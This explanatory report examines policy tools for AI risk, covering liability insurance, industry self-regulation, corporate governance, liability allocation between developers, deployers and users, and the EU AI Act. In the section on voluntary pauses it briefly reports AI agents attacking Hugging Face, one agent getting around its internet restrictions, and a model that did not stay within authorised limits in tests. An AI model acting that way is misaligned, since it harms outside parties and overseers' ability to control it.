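The stronger scheme would not arise by itself. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might offer cover of several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. Probably no insurer would sell cover above $500 million. Trout prefers a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for example, is owned by nuclear power companies. Developers would have an incentive to check one another, and they could lend the mutual their engineers. If they refused to create one, the government could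 threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Even $2 billion of cover may give an insurer too little reason to require costly safety measures. If a disaster that exhausts the policy has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected payout is $2 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $1 million, so it would not insist on a measure that costs the developer $300 million. If the developer's premium were 10% of the maximum payout, or $200 million, halving it would save the developer $100 million, which is still less than the measure costs. Trout replies that above some level of damage, a larger potential bill probably adds little to a company's safety efforts. In this example, however, the developer would buy the measure only if its potential bill included the remaining $998 billion of harm.

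The risk of bankruptcy might make the insurer more cautious than this calculation suggests. One $2 billion claim could bankrupt a specialised mutual, and its managers would have no other business to fall back on, so they might reasonably demand precautions that an ordinary insurer would not.

Insurers also need data to set prices, and frontier AI has little history of accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, argue that insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's risk from another's. Trout answers that insurers could still charge according to how widely a company deploys its models, which would at least discourage reckless expansion. But a premium based on scale, like a compute tax, would not fall if a company were more careful.

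Trout's examples suggest that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. That percentage somewhat understates insurers' losses from the attack, because the drug company Merck, whose losses were among the largest, claimed under property policies. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI probably involves both kinds of danger.

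Losses from AI may also occur at the same time. Insurance works best when customers have accidents independently, so that premiums from many pay for the losses of a few. Thousands of companies may build products on the same model, and a single flaw could affect all of them at once. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, so a $1 trillion disaster would consume almost all of it. Trout suggests that the government could insure losses too large for the private market and charge premiums based on risk. Such a premium would in effect be a corrective tax, and the government would again have to estimate the risk.

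The evidence that insurers improve safety is mixed. One American study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Other research suggests that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution but may increase small, frequent spills. Insurers have taught employers how to avoid lawsuits without treating their workers better, and cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information. Insurance against AI catastrophes resembles the more successful cases in its size and small number of customers, but it resembles cyber insurance in that many of the threats come from criminals who change their methods. Trout accepts that private oversight could leave the government without its own expertise, so compulsory insurance seems safer as an addition to public regulation than as a replacement.

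### What insurers cover now

The present insurance market is far from what Trout proposes. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) reports that the German reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic's share-offering document shows why developers want it. The company has promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain losses, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

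Ordinary business insurance is becoming narrower. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

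Under the exclusions, a company whose chatbot contributed to a suicide might have to defend itself without its general liability insurer. A bank whose chatbot gave a customer bad advice would normally turn to its professional liability policy, but the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies and for those that protect company directors (Insurance Journal, 2026). Cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a company's business (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026).

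Specialist AI insurance fills some of the gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most products built on large language models. Insurers often test a system before covering it, so even a small policy can give a deployer a form of outside audit. But those tests mostly concern a product's likely errors and reveal less about whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

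Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a stronger market for AI insurance. Insurers' retreat from AI has mixed effects on safety. A rich developer without insurance must pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a small deployer may abandon a useful product, or sell it without insurance and leave injured customers with nobody able to compensate them.

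## How far can AI developers regulate themselves?

Taxes, subsidies and insurance all depend on an outsider who can measure a developer's risks. Developers already measure many of those risks themselves, so a government might instead let them write their own safety rules and police one another.

### The case for self-regulation

Self-regulation leaves decisions to the people who know the most. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggest that the gap in expertise between regulators and companies may be even wider in AI than in other industries. They also suggest that developers might escape a national regulator by working abroad, and that governments competing for military AI may not want to restrain it. A company can also rewrite its safety plan in days, while Colorado took two years to replace its AI Act.

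Voluntary rules also reduce the danger of legislating too early, because a bad idea does less damage in a voluntary trial than in a statute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such rules let companies try different approaches and use the same one in several countries.

Reputation gives companies a reason to take part in self-regulation. The public often judges an industry by its worst member, so careful companies may want to discipline careless ones. Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. Frontier AI may now be such an industry, given the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

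Developers could regulate themselves well, but whether they would depends on three conditions. Somebody must be able to see what each company does, the companies must be able to punish any company that breaks the rules, and the state must be ready to step in if they don't punish it.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each test their next model carefully or rush it out. The table gives their profits in invented units, with A's profit first.

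| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A is hasty** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to rush or be careful. If B is careful, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A earns more by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 3, though each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains 2 by breaking it.

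A penalty can solve this problem. A company gains an extra 2 by rushing whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice. If the expected penalty is only 1.5, both companies still rush, and each ends up with a payoff of 1.5. If outsiders catch only one hasty release in four, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 8.

Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes deter each other from rushing by threatening to rush in return. Suppose each company is careful until it catches the other rushing, then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 2 at once and loses 3 in each round afterwards. It will stay careful if it values each round's profit at 40% or more of the previous round's. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 63%. A developer that expects its next model to win the race outright cares little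 about later rounds, so the threat would not restrain it. Carrying out the threat also endangers the public, because it means more rushing.

The example assumes that the companies do better when both are careful. If haste harmed only outsiders, two hasty companies might earn 7 each and would have no reason to write a safety rule. Self-regulation can prevent a race that hurts the whole industry, but it protects outsiders only if harming them eventually loses the industry customers or leads to new laws.

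Whoever enforces the rule also needs a reason to do the work. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators, who copy whichever behaviour pays best in their own group. The regulators can be private audit firms. A developer gains from complying only if

*x × z × u > c*

where *x* is the share of users who adopt AI, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, *u* is the punishment and *c* is the cost of safety. If safety costs 2, everyone uses AI and half the regulators do their job, the punishment must exceed 4.

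In the basic model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they check anyone, so they stop checking, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers. Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps, but once every developer is careful, the payments stop and checking again costs regulators money without earning them any. Alalawi and colleagues find that enforcement also improves if users can see which regulators are lax and refuse to trust products they oversee, as long as enforcement isn't too expensive. For this to work with chatbots, users would need far more information about auditors than they have now.

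### The chemical industry's experiment

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. Several accidents had badly damaged its reputation, including the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution targets, and a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

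Members of Responsible Care assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for poor results. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether it worked, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, but they owned about a third of the plants.

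King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions differed from the prediction. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year, or roughly a ninth of the typical variation in companies' annual improvement.

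That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This stricter test had little data, because it could use only the few companies that joined or left during the study. The data therefore do not show that membership made companies worse, but they provide no evidence that it made them better.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make their later progress look slower. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered.

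*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the same weaknesses in general terms. Companies that behave badly join to look better, members do less than they promised, and non-members benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

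The chemical industry's association later replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes share features including pressure from governments or campaign groups and impartial checks on members.

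### How AI companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

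The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Every company described what its models could do, which helps to sell them. The researchers were satisfied only with OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements for sharing information with the government.

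These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company could have kept a promise without publishing proof. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and secrecy about security is partly justified. But each of the three indicators on protecting weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed behaviour, since companies may have reported practices they would have adopted anyway.

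The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, disclosed more than other developers, averaging 74% against 41%. This is encouraging compared with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, which attracted the dirtier companies. However, the forum's members are also large companies with the staff to write reports.

### Broken pledges and voluntary pauses

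In a race between AI developers, the most important promise a company can make is to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic thus withdrew its promise to accept a much smaller profit than a rival that carried on. McDonnell and Rozenshtein offer some defence of this position, since one company's caution does little to reduce a catastrophic risk if its competitors carry on. But other companies can hardly rely on a promise to pause if it lapses whenever the race is close.

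Developers nevertheless slowed their own work later in the year. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

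These decisions show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that companies would protect people who aren't their customers from a risk the public hadn't noticed, because the pauses followed embarrassing incidents and a developer loses customers if its agents disobey them. Each company also decided for itself when to resume, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether it had waited long enough.

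### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 accepted more scrutiny than in 2023 by promising to hire outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls also do not appear to cover the wider industry. CNA reports that the signatories agreed in December to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but they will write those standards themselves.

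| Scheme | Who checks members | What happens to a member that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members assess themselves | Possible expulsion, never used |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute's inspectors | The institute can tell a regulator that can close the plant |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Nobody | No penalty |
| White House Accord of 2026 | An auditor hired by the company, then a board committee | The committee orders repairs |

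The Accord's inspections are closer to the nuclear model than its penalties are. The Accord gives no regulator the power to act if a board committee ignores a bad audit. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what the government expects. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials had not published their rules for frontier models and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

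Developers face mixed signals about the threat of government action. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Yet *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating whether leading developers have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is also studying how existing liability laws apply to developers. State attorneys general probably pose the more credible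 threat at present, because they have already sued.

### Agreements to slow down

Both developers in the race would gain from an agreement to be careful, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. If two developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, they would risk having a similar safety defense rejected.

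White House encouragement would not necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies fixing prices could not rely on the tacit approval of government officials. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

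Developers have more freedom to agree on a common safety test or share information about weaknesses, since they would still compete on price and quality. Each can also pause alone. Punishment is harder because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that an industry can impose on its own members. A trade association may therefore be unable to impose the expected penalty of more than 2 that the race requires. Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, or a regulator could order every developer to pause, which would remove the need for an agreement.

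### Can a company's legal form restrain it?

A developer can try to bind itself through its corporate form, even if it cannot bind its rivals. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to pursue profit. A public benefit corporation also has a stated social purpose, which its directors must weigh against profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this form weak by itself, because directors can treat the purpose as a pretext and the public cannot remove them.

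*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts how the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain "amoral drift", the process by which even shareholders with a conscience may let a company abandon its mission. For example, a bidder for a company with a million shares might offer $10 a share above the market price and plan to raise profits in a way that does $50 million of harm to other people. If a single owner counted each dollar of harm to others as a 50-cent loss to himself, he would refuse the offer, because he would gain $10 million and count the harm as a $25 million loss. But if a million people with the same concern for others own one share each, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the outcome, each counts the harm as only $2.50 and accepts the $10. Directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt the harmful strategy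 before any bidder appears.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with a safety mission holds special shares designed to elect three of its five directors, so a bidder that bought every other share would still not control the board. This protection matters more now that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. However, the company's advisers say that the people who can sue to enforce the trust include large, long-standing shareholders. These shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who allow something unsafe but profitable.

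OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board controlled its profit-making business. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor and supplier. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that companies guarded against shareholders but not against "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. OpenAI's main business has since become a public benefit corporation.

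Nonprofit control has worked better in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many ordinary businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find these businesses as profitable as comparable firms, with some evidence of greater social benefit. But a Danish manufacturer doesn't usually need billions of dollars of new capital to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge fits Hart and Zingales's account, although trustees who cared only about safety might also have concluded that it was useless for the company to pause if its rivals did not.

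McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could give lighter regulation or public contracts to companies with stronger governance, and appoint one or a few of their directors. They warn that this might make regulators too lax. Lighter rules would reward a governance structure that has not yet been shown to reduce risk. A government-appointed director would be useful even if the structure failed, because she could see internal warnings like those OpenAI's staff received weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

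## Should developers, deployers or users carry the duty?

Whatever instrument a government chooses, it must decide who has to obey or pay. In the case of the fraudulent refund, the developer could have trained its model to be harder to deceive, the airline could have capped refunds, and the fraudster could have chosen not to lie. Economists usually start by asking which of them could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost.

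### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a test for courts, in which a judge asks who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and to act on the answer, rather than having to make the comparison herself.

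In an invented example, false stories cost an airline $900,000 a year in refunds. The developer could retrain its model to resist them for $200,000, while the airline could have staff check large claims for $500,000, so the developer is the least-cost avoider. But if the losses came from a mistake in the airline's own instructions, which it could correct for $5,000, the airline would be the least-cost avoider. The least-cost avoider for a single product can therefore change depending on what goes wrong.

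Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) raises the possibility that it doesn't matter who carries the duty. Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he will keep fewer cattle whenever that costs him less than the crops are worth. If he needn't pay, the farmer will offer him money to do the same. The herd ends up the same size either way, provided bargaining costs nothing and both men can pay what they owe.

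The airline and the developer could strike the same kind of bargain. If the airline bears the fraud losses, it will offer the developer between $200,000 and $500,000 to retrain the model. If the developer bears them, it will retrain the model without being asked. The retraining costs $200,000 in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it.

Coase recognized that bargaining costs money in practice, and much of his article concerns the effects of those costs. If negotiating the retraining and checking that it worked cost $350,000, the airline would have its staff check claims instead. Society would then spend $300,000 more than necessary, which a law that put the losses on the developer would prevent.

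### Why AI contracts fall short

Several of Coase's assumptions fail in the AI industry. A large developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses on standard terms, which a small deployer has little power to change. People outside the supply chain cannot bargain. A hospital that criminals attack using a model has no contract with the developer and had no reason to seek one before the attack.

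Information is also scattered along the chain, as the refund example showed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a deployer could in theory obtain the information it lacks by contract. In practice, developers want to keep that information confidential, and a deployer has to know what to ask for. Some dangers arise only when components from different companies interact, so there may be no company that knows about them.

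A deployer also cannot easily check how much safety work it is paying for. The parties may be unable to pay for the worst harms (the judgment-proof problem).

Contracts work better for some risks. In 2023, Microsoft announced that it would protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI software had generated. Copyright owners can identify themselves, courts know how to value their losses, and Microsoft can afford to pay them. Few of these conditions hold for a cyberattack on strangers.

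### How a duty on deployers can backfire

A weak rule on deployers can make products less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. But many people's first instinct is to regulate the deployer, because harm usually depends on how somebody uses a model.

In their model, a regulator may first set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both. The two companies agree how to share revenue, the developer builds a certain amount of safety into its model, and the deployer then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, each company receives half, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *a* and the final level is *s*, their payoffs are:

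*Developer: ½ × s − a²*

*Deployer: ½ × s − (s − a)²*

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than the half unit of revenue it would receive. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current level of 0.5. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer must now do all the safety work. It will do so, because it still earns 0.04, which is better than abandoning the product. The developer receives half of 0.4 at no cost, or 0.2, which is more than it earned before. It therefore stops working on safety, and the final level falls to 0.4. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

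A second floor, requiring the developer to add at least 0.25, restores the original level. Higher floors on both companies do much better, as the table shows.

| Floors | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer 0.25, deployer 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
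| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Promises alone could not have achieved this, because once the developer had added 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.31 if it broke its promise and added only 0.25, compared with earning 0.25 if it kept its promise. An enforceable contract would solve the problem, as Coase's argument predicts. Where the companies cannot write one, regulation can take its place, which may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

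A demanding safety floor for the deployer alone also achieves a safety level of 1, but the deployer only breaks even, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of business. The choice of regulated party therefore affects which firms stay in the market as well as product safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak safety floor on the deployer will backfire however the companies divide revenue, as long as each gets a share. The danger is smaller when the deployer's share is large. Their model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that customers pay for it. Customers pay little for protection that benefits strangers, so where strangers bear the harm, both companies would probably start from a lower level of safety than in the table.

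### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a minimum standard for deployers never reduces the developer's investment in safety in a model with one developer and several competing deployers. The deployers lose money when their products cause accidents, and either they or the developer can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

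Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost curve and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of investment and negotiation probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies fix the developer's share of revenue before either starts work, so the developer loses nothing when the deployer's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates its fee. A deployer facing expensive safety work will pay less for the AI model, so the developer bears part of any cost it leaves to the deployer.

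Changing only the payment in the earlier example has a similar effect. If the developer adds its safety first and the companies then agree a fixed fee that splits the deployer's expected profit equally, the developer adds 0.25 as before. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from extra safety, so it adds 0.5, and the product reaches 0.75. A floor of 0.4 changes nothing. A floor of 0.9 raises the developer's contribution to 0.3, because doing less would reduce its fee.

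Backfiring is therefore most likely where a developer's income doesn't depend on its customers' compliance costs. Many deployers pay a published price per unit of text. Neither economic model matches this market exactly, because a developer can revise the price after building its AI model, but a small deployer cannot negotiate it. A legislature that cannot tell which economic model is closer has a reason to regulate both developers and deployers, since a modest duty on the developer prevents backfiring in the first and doesn't reduce safety in the second.

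Tsoy's model also gives a result close to Coase's. If the law moves an existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and everybody's profits and safety investment stay the same. This holds only if the companies negotiate the deployers' safety work along with the fee. Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic risks, for which there would be no money to pay compensation.

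Even in this model, the developer may do too little safety work, because the work benefits every deployer and the developer's fees capture only part of that benefit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. A minimum standard for the developer can correct this, although one that is too strict could drive it out of the market.

Competition among deployers does not reliably solve the problem either. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find that when the developer's prices are held fixed, price competition makes deployers spend less on adapting a model and quality competition makes them spend more. They do not study safety rules, so their result applies to safety only if customers can recognise a safer product.

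### Who will check the answers?

Liability also affects whether anyone checks a model's answers before acting on them. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a professional, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system before deciding on a risky treatment. The system sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces a plausible answer without a sound basis. The doctor can pay to check the answer, though a check may miss the mistake. She is a deployer because she uses the system in her work.

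If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, she makes efficient decisions about when to check and when to operate. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI system's accuracy, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may check too little and take too many risks because the developer will pay for her mistakes. Concern for her reputation can also push her the other way, so that she rejects a worthwhile treatment.

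De Chiara and colleagues conclude that deployer liability can be the better choice only if it leads professionals to check the AI's output. In their numerical illustration, a bad outcome harms the patient five times as much as the treatment benefits the doctor, and a check catches 80% of hallucinations. Under these assumptions, a liable doctor checks a favourable answer if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range she doesn't give the treatment, and above it she trusts the system without checking. Deployer liability produces the larger joint benefit until reliability reaches roughly 65%. Beyond that point, the gain in accuracy from developer liability outweighs the loss of checks.

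The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. For example, in 2023 a New York lawyer cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, which he could have discovered by looking them up. A duty on lawyers to check makes sense as long as such mistakes are common and checking is easy, but it will make less sense if the mistakes become rare and lawyers stop checking.

The case for deployer liability would be stronger if buyers could see how accurate a system was, because they would then pay for improvements, and holding the doctor liable would be fully efficient. Publishing reliable test results would therefore make it safer to put duties on deployers. The case would be weaker if the law could make the doctor liable only when she had not checked the system's answer, and the developer liable when she had. Such a rule can give both a reason to take care, but doctors would sometimes make pointless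 checks to protect themselves, and a court would need proof that they had checked.

### How the European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on several parties at once, including providers and deployers. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This includes both the company that trains a model and a firm that builds a product on it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work. The table shows how the Act would treat a credit-scoring tool, which it classes as high-risk. The duties for such tools do not apply until December 2027.

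| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the underlying model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing; inform firms that build on the model; respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| The same company, if its model is among the most capable | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
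| Software firm that builds and sells the tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check data quality; write instructions; make human oversight possible; assess the tool before sale and monitor it afterwards |
| Bank that uses the tool | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign competent staff to oversee the tool; check the data it enters; monitor the tool and keep logs; stop using it if a risk appears |
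| Person using AI for private purposes | Neither | None of the above |

The Act thus sets minimum requirements for both ends of the chain, as Laufer and colleagues recommend. But for most general-purpose models, the developer's requirements are largely paperwork. Only developers of the most capable models must reduce risks, so other developers could still leave most of the safety work to their customers. Reed and colleagues add that the information developers must hand over is generic, because developers cannot predict how one bank's use will differ from another's.

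A company that changes an AI system can acquire a provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens in three situations:

- The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to score loan applicants.

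The original provider must then normally cooperate and give the new provider the technical information it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The rule follows the least-cost avoider principle fairly closely, because the company that chose the new purpose knows what that purpose is.

The test is different for changes to a general-purpose model itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and their duties then cover only the modification. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. However, removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power, so someone who does this and republishes the model may never become its provider.

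### Users who intend harm

A deliberate wrongdoer can nearly always prevent the harm most easily, by not causing it. Criminal law therefore already places a duty on users, but it deters only those who expect to be caught. If a fraudster gains $1,000 from each false claim and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $100,000 for him to lose money on average. He probably doesn't have that much, and a terrorist may not care about punishment.

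According to De Chiara and colleagues, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found in 2005 that making users of dangerous products solely liable works if the users have enough money and can see how safe the product is. Otherwise, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. Under this rule, if a user with $50,000 caused $10 million of harm with an AI model, the developer would owe the remaining $9.95 million. This would give the developer a reason to watch for suspicious customers and build stronger safeguards.

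Such a rule suits a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can see requests from many deployers' products, while each deployer sees only its own customers. If a criminal split a project among five chatbots built on the same model, the developer might notice even if none of the five deployers did. The deployer usually knows more about who the customer is, so each would need to report suspicions to the other. The rule's main drawback is that a developer facing large bills would also turn away honest users whose work looks dangerous, such as security researchers and biologists.

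A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over how the model is used, so any duty on it must apply before publication. Making the developer pay for a user's later crimes would still influence its decision to publish. But it would also discourage publishing useful models with little potential for harm, which is a reason to limit the rule to models with dangerous capabilities.

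A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can monitor customers better than the developer can, so it should carry the duty to monitor them. It may also have more safety work to do. In Tsoy's model, products built on an open-weight model generally receive less safety investment, because no developer is paid to add safety training.

### Cloud suppliers as gatekeepers

A government could also enlist companies that neither build nor use the dangerous product. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines laws that make a third party responsible for preventing wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as when a pharmacist refuses to fill a suspicious prescription. Kraakman argued that such laws work under four conditions: ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper lacks a sufficient private reason to act, wrongdoers cannot easily get the same help elsewhere, and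 the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

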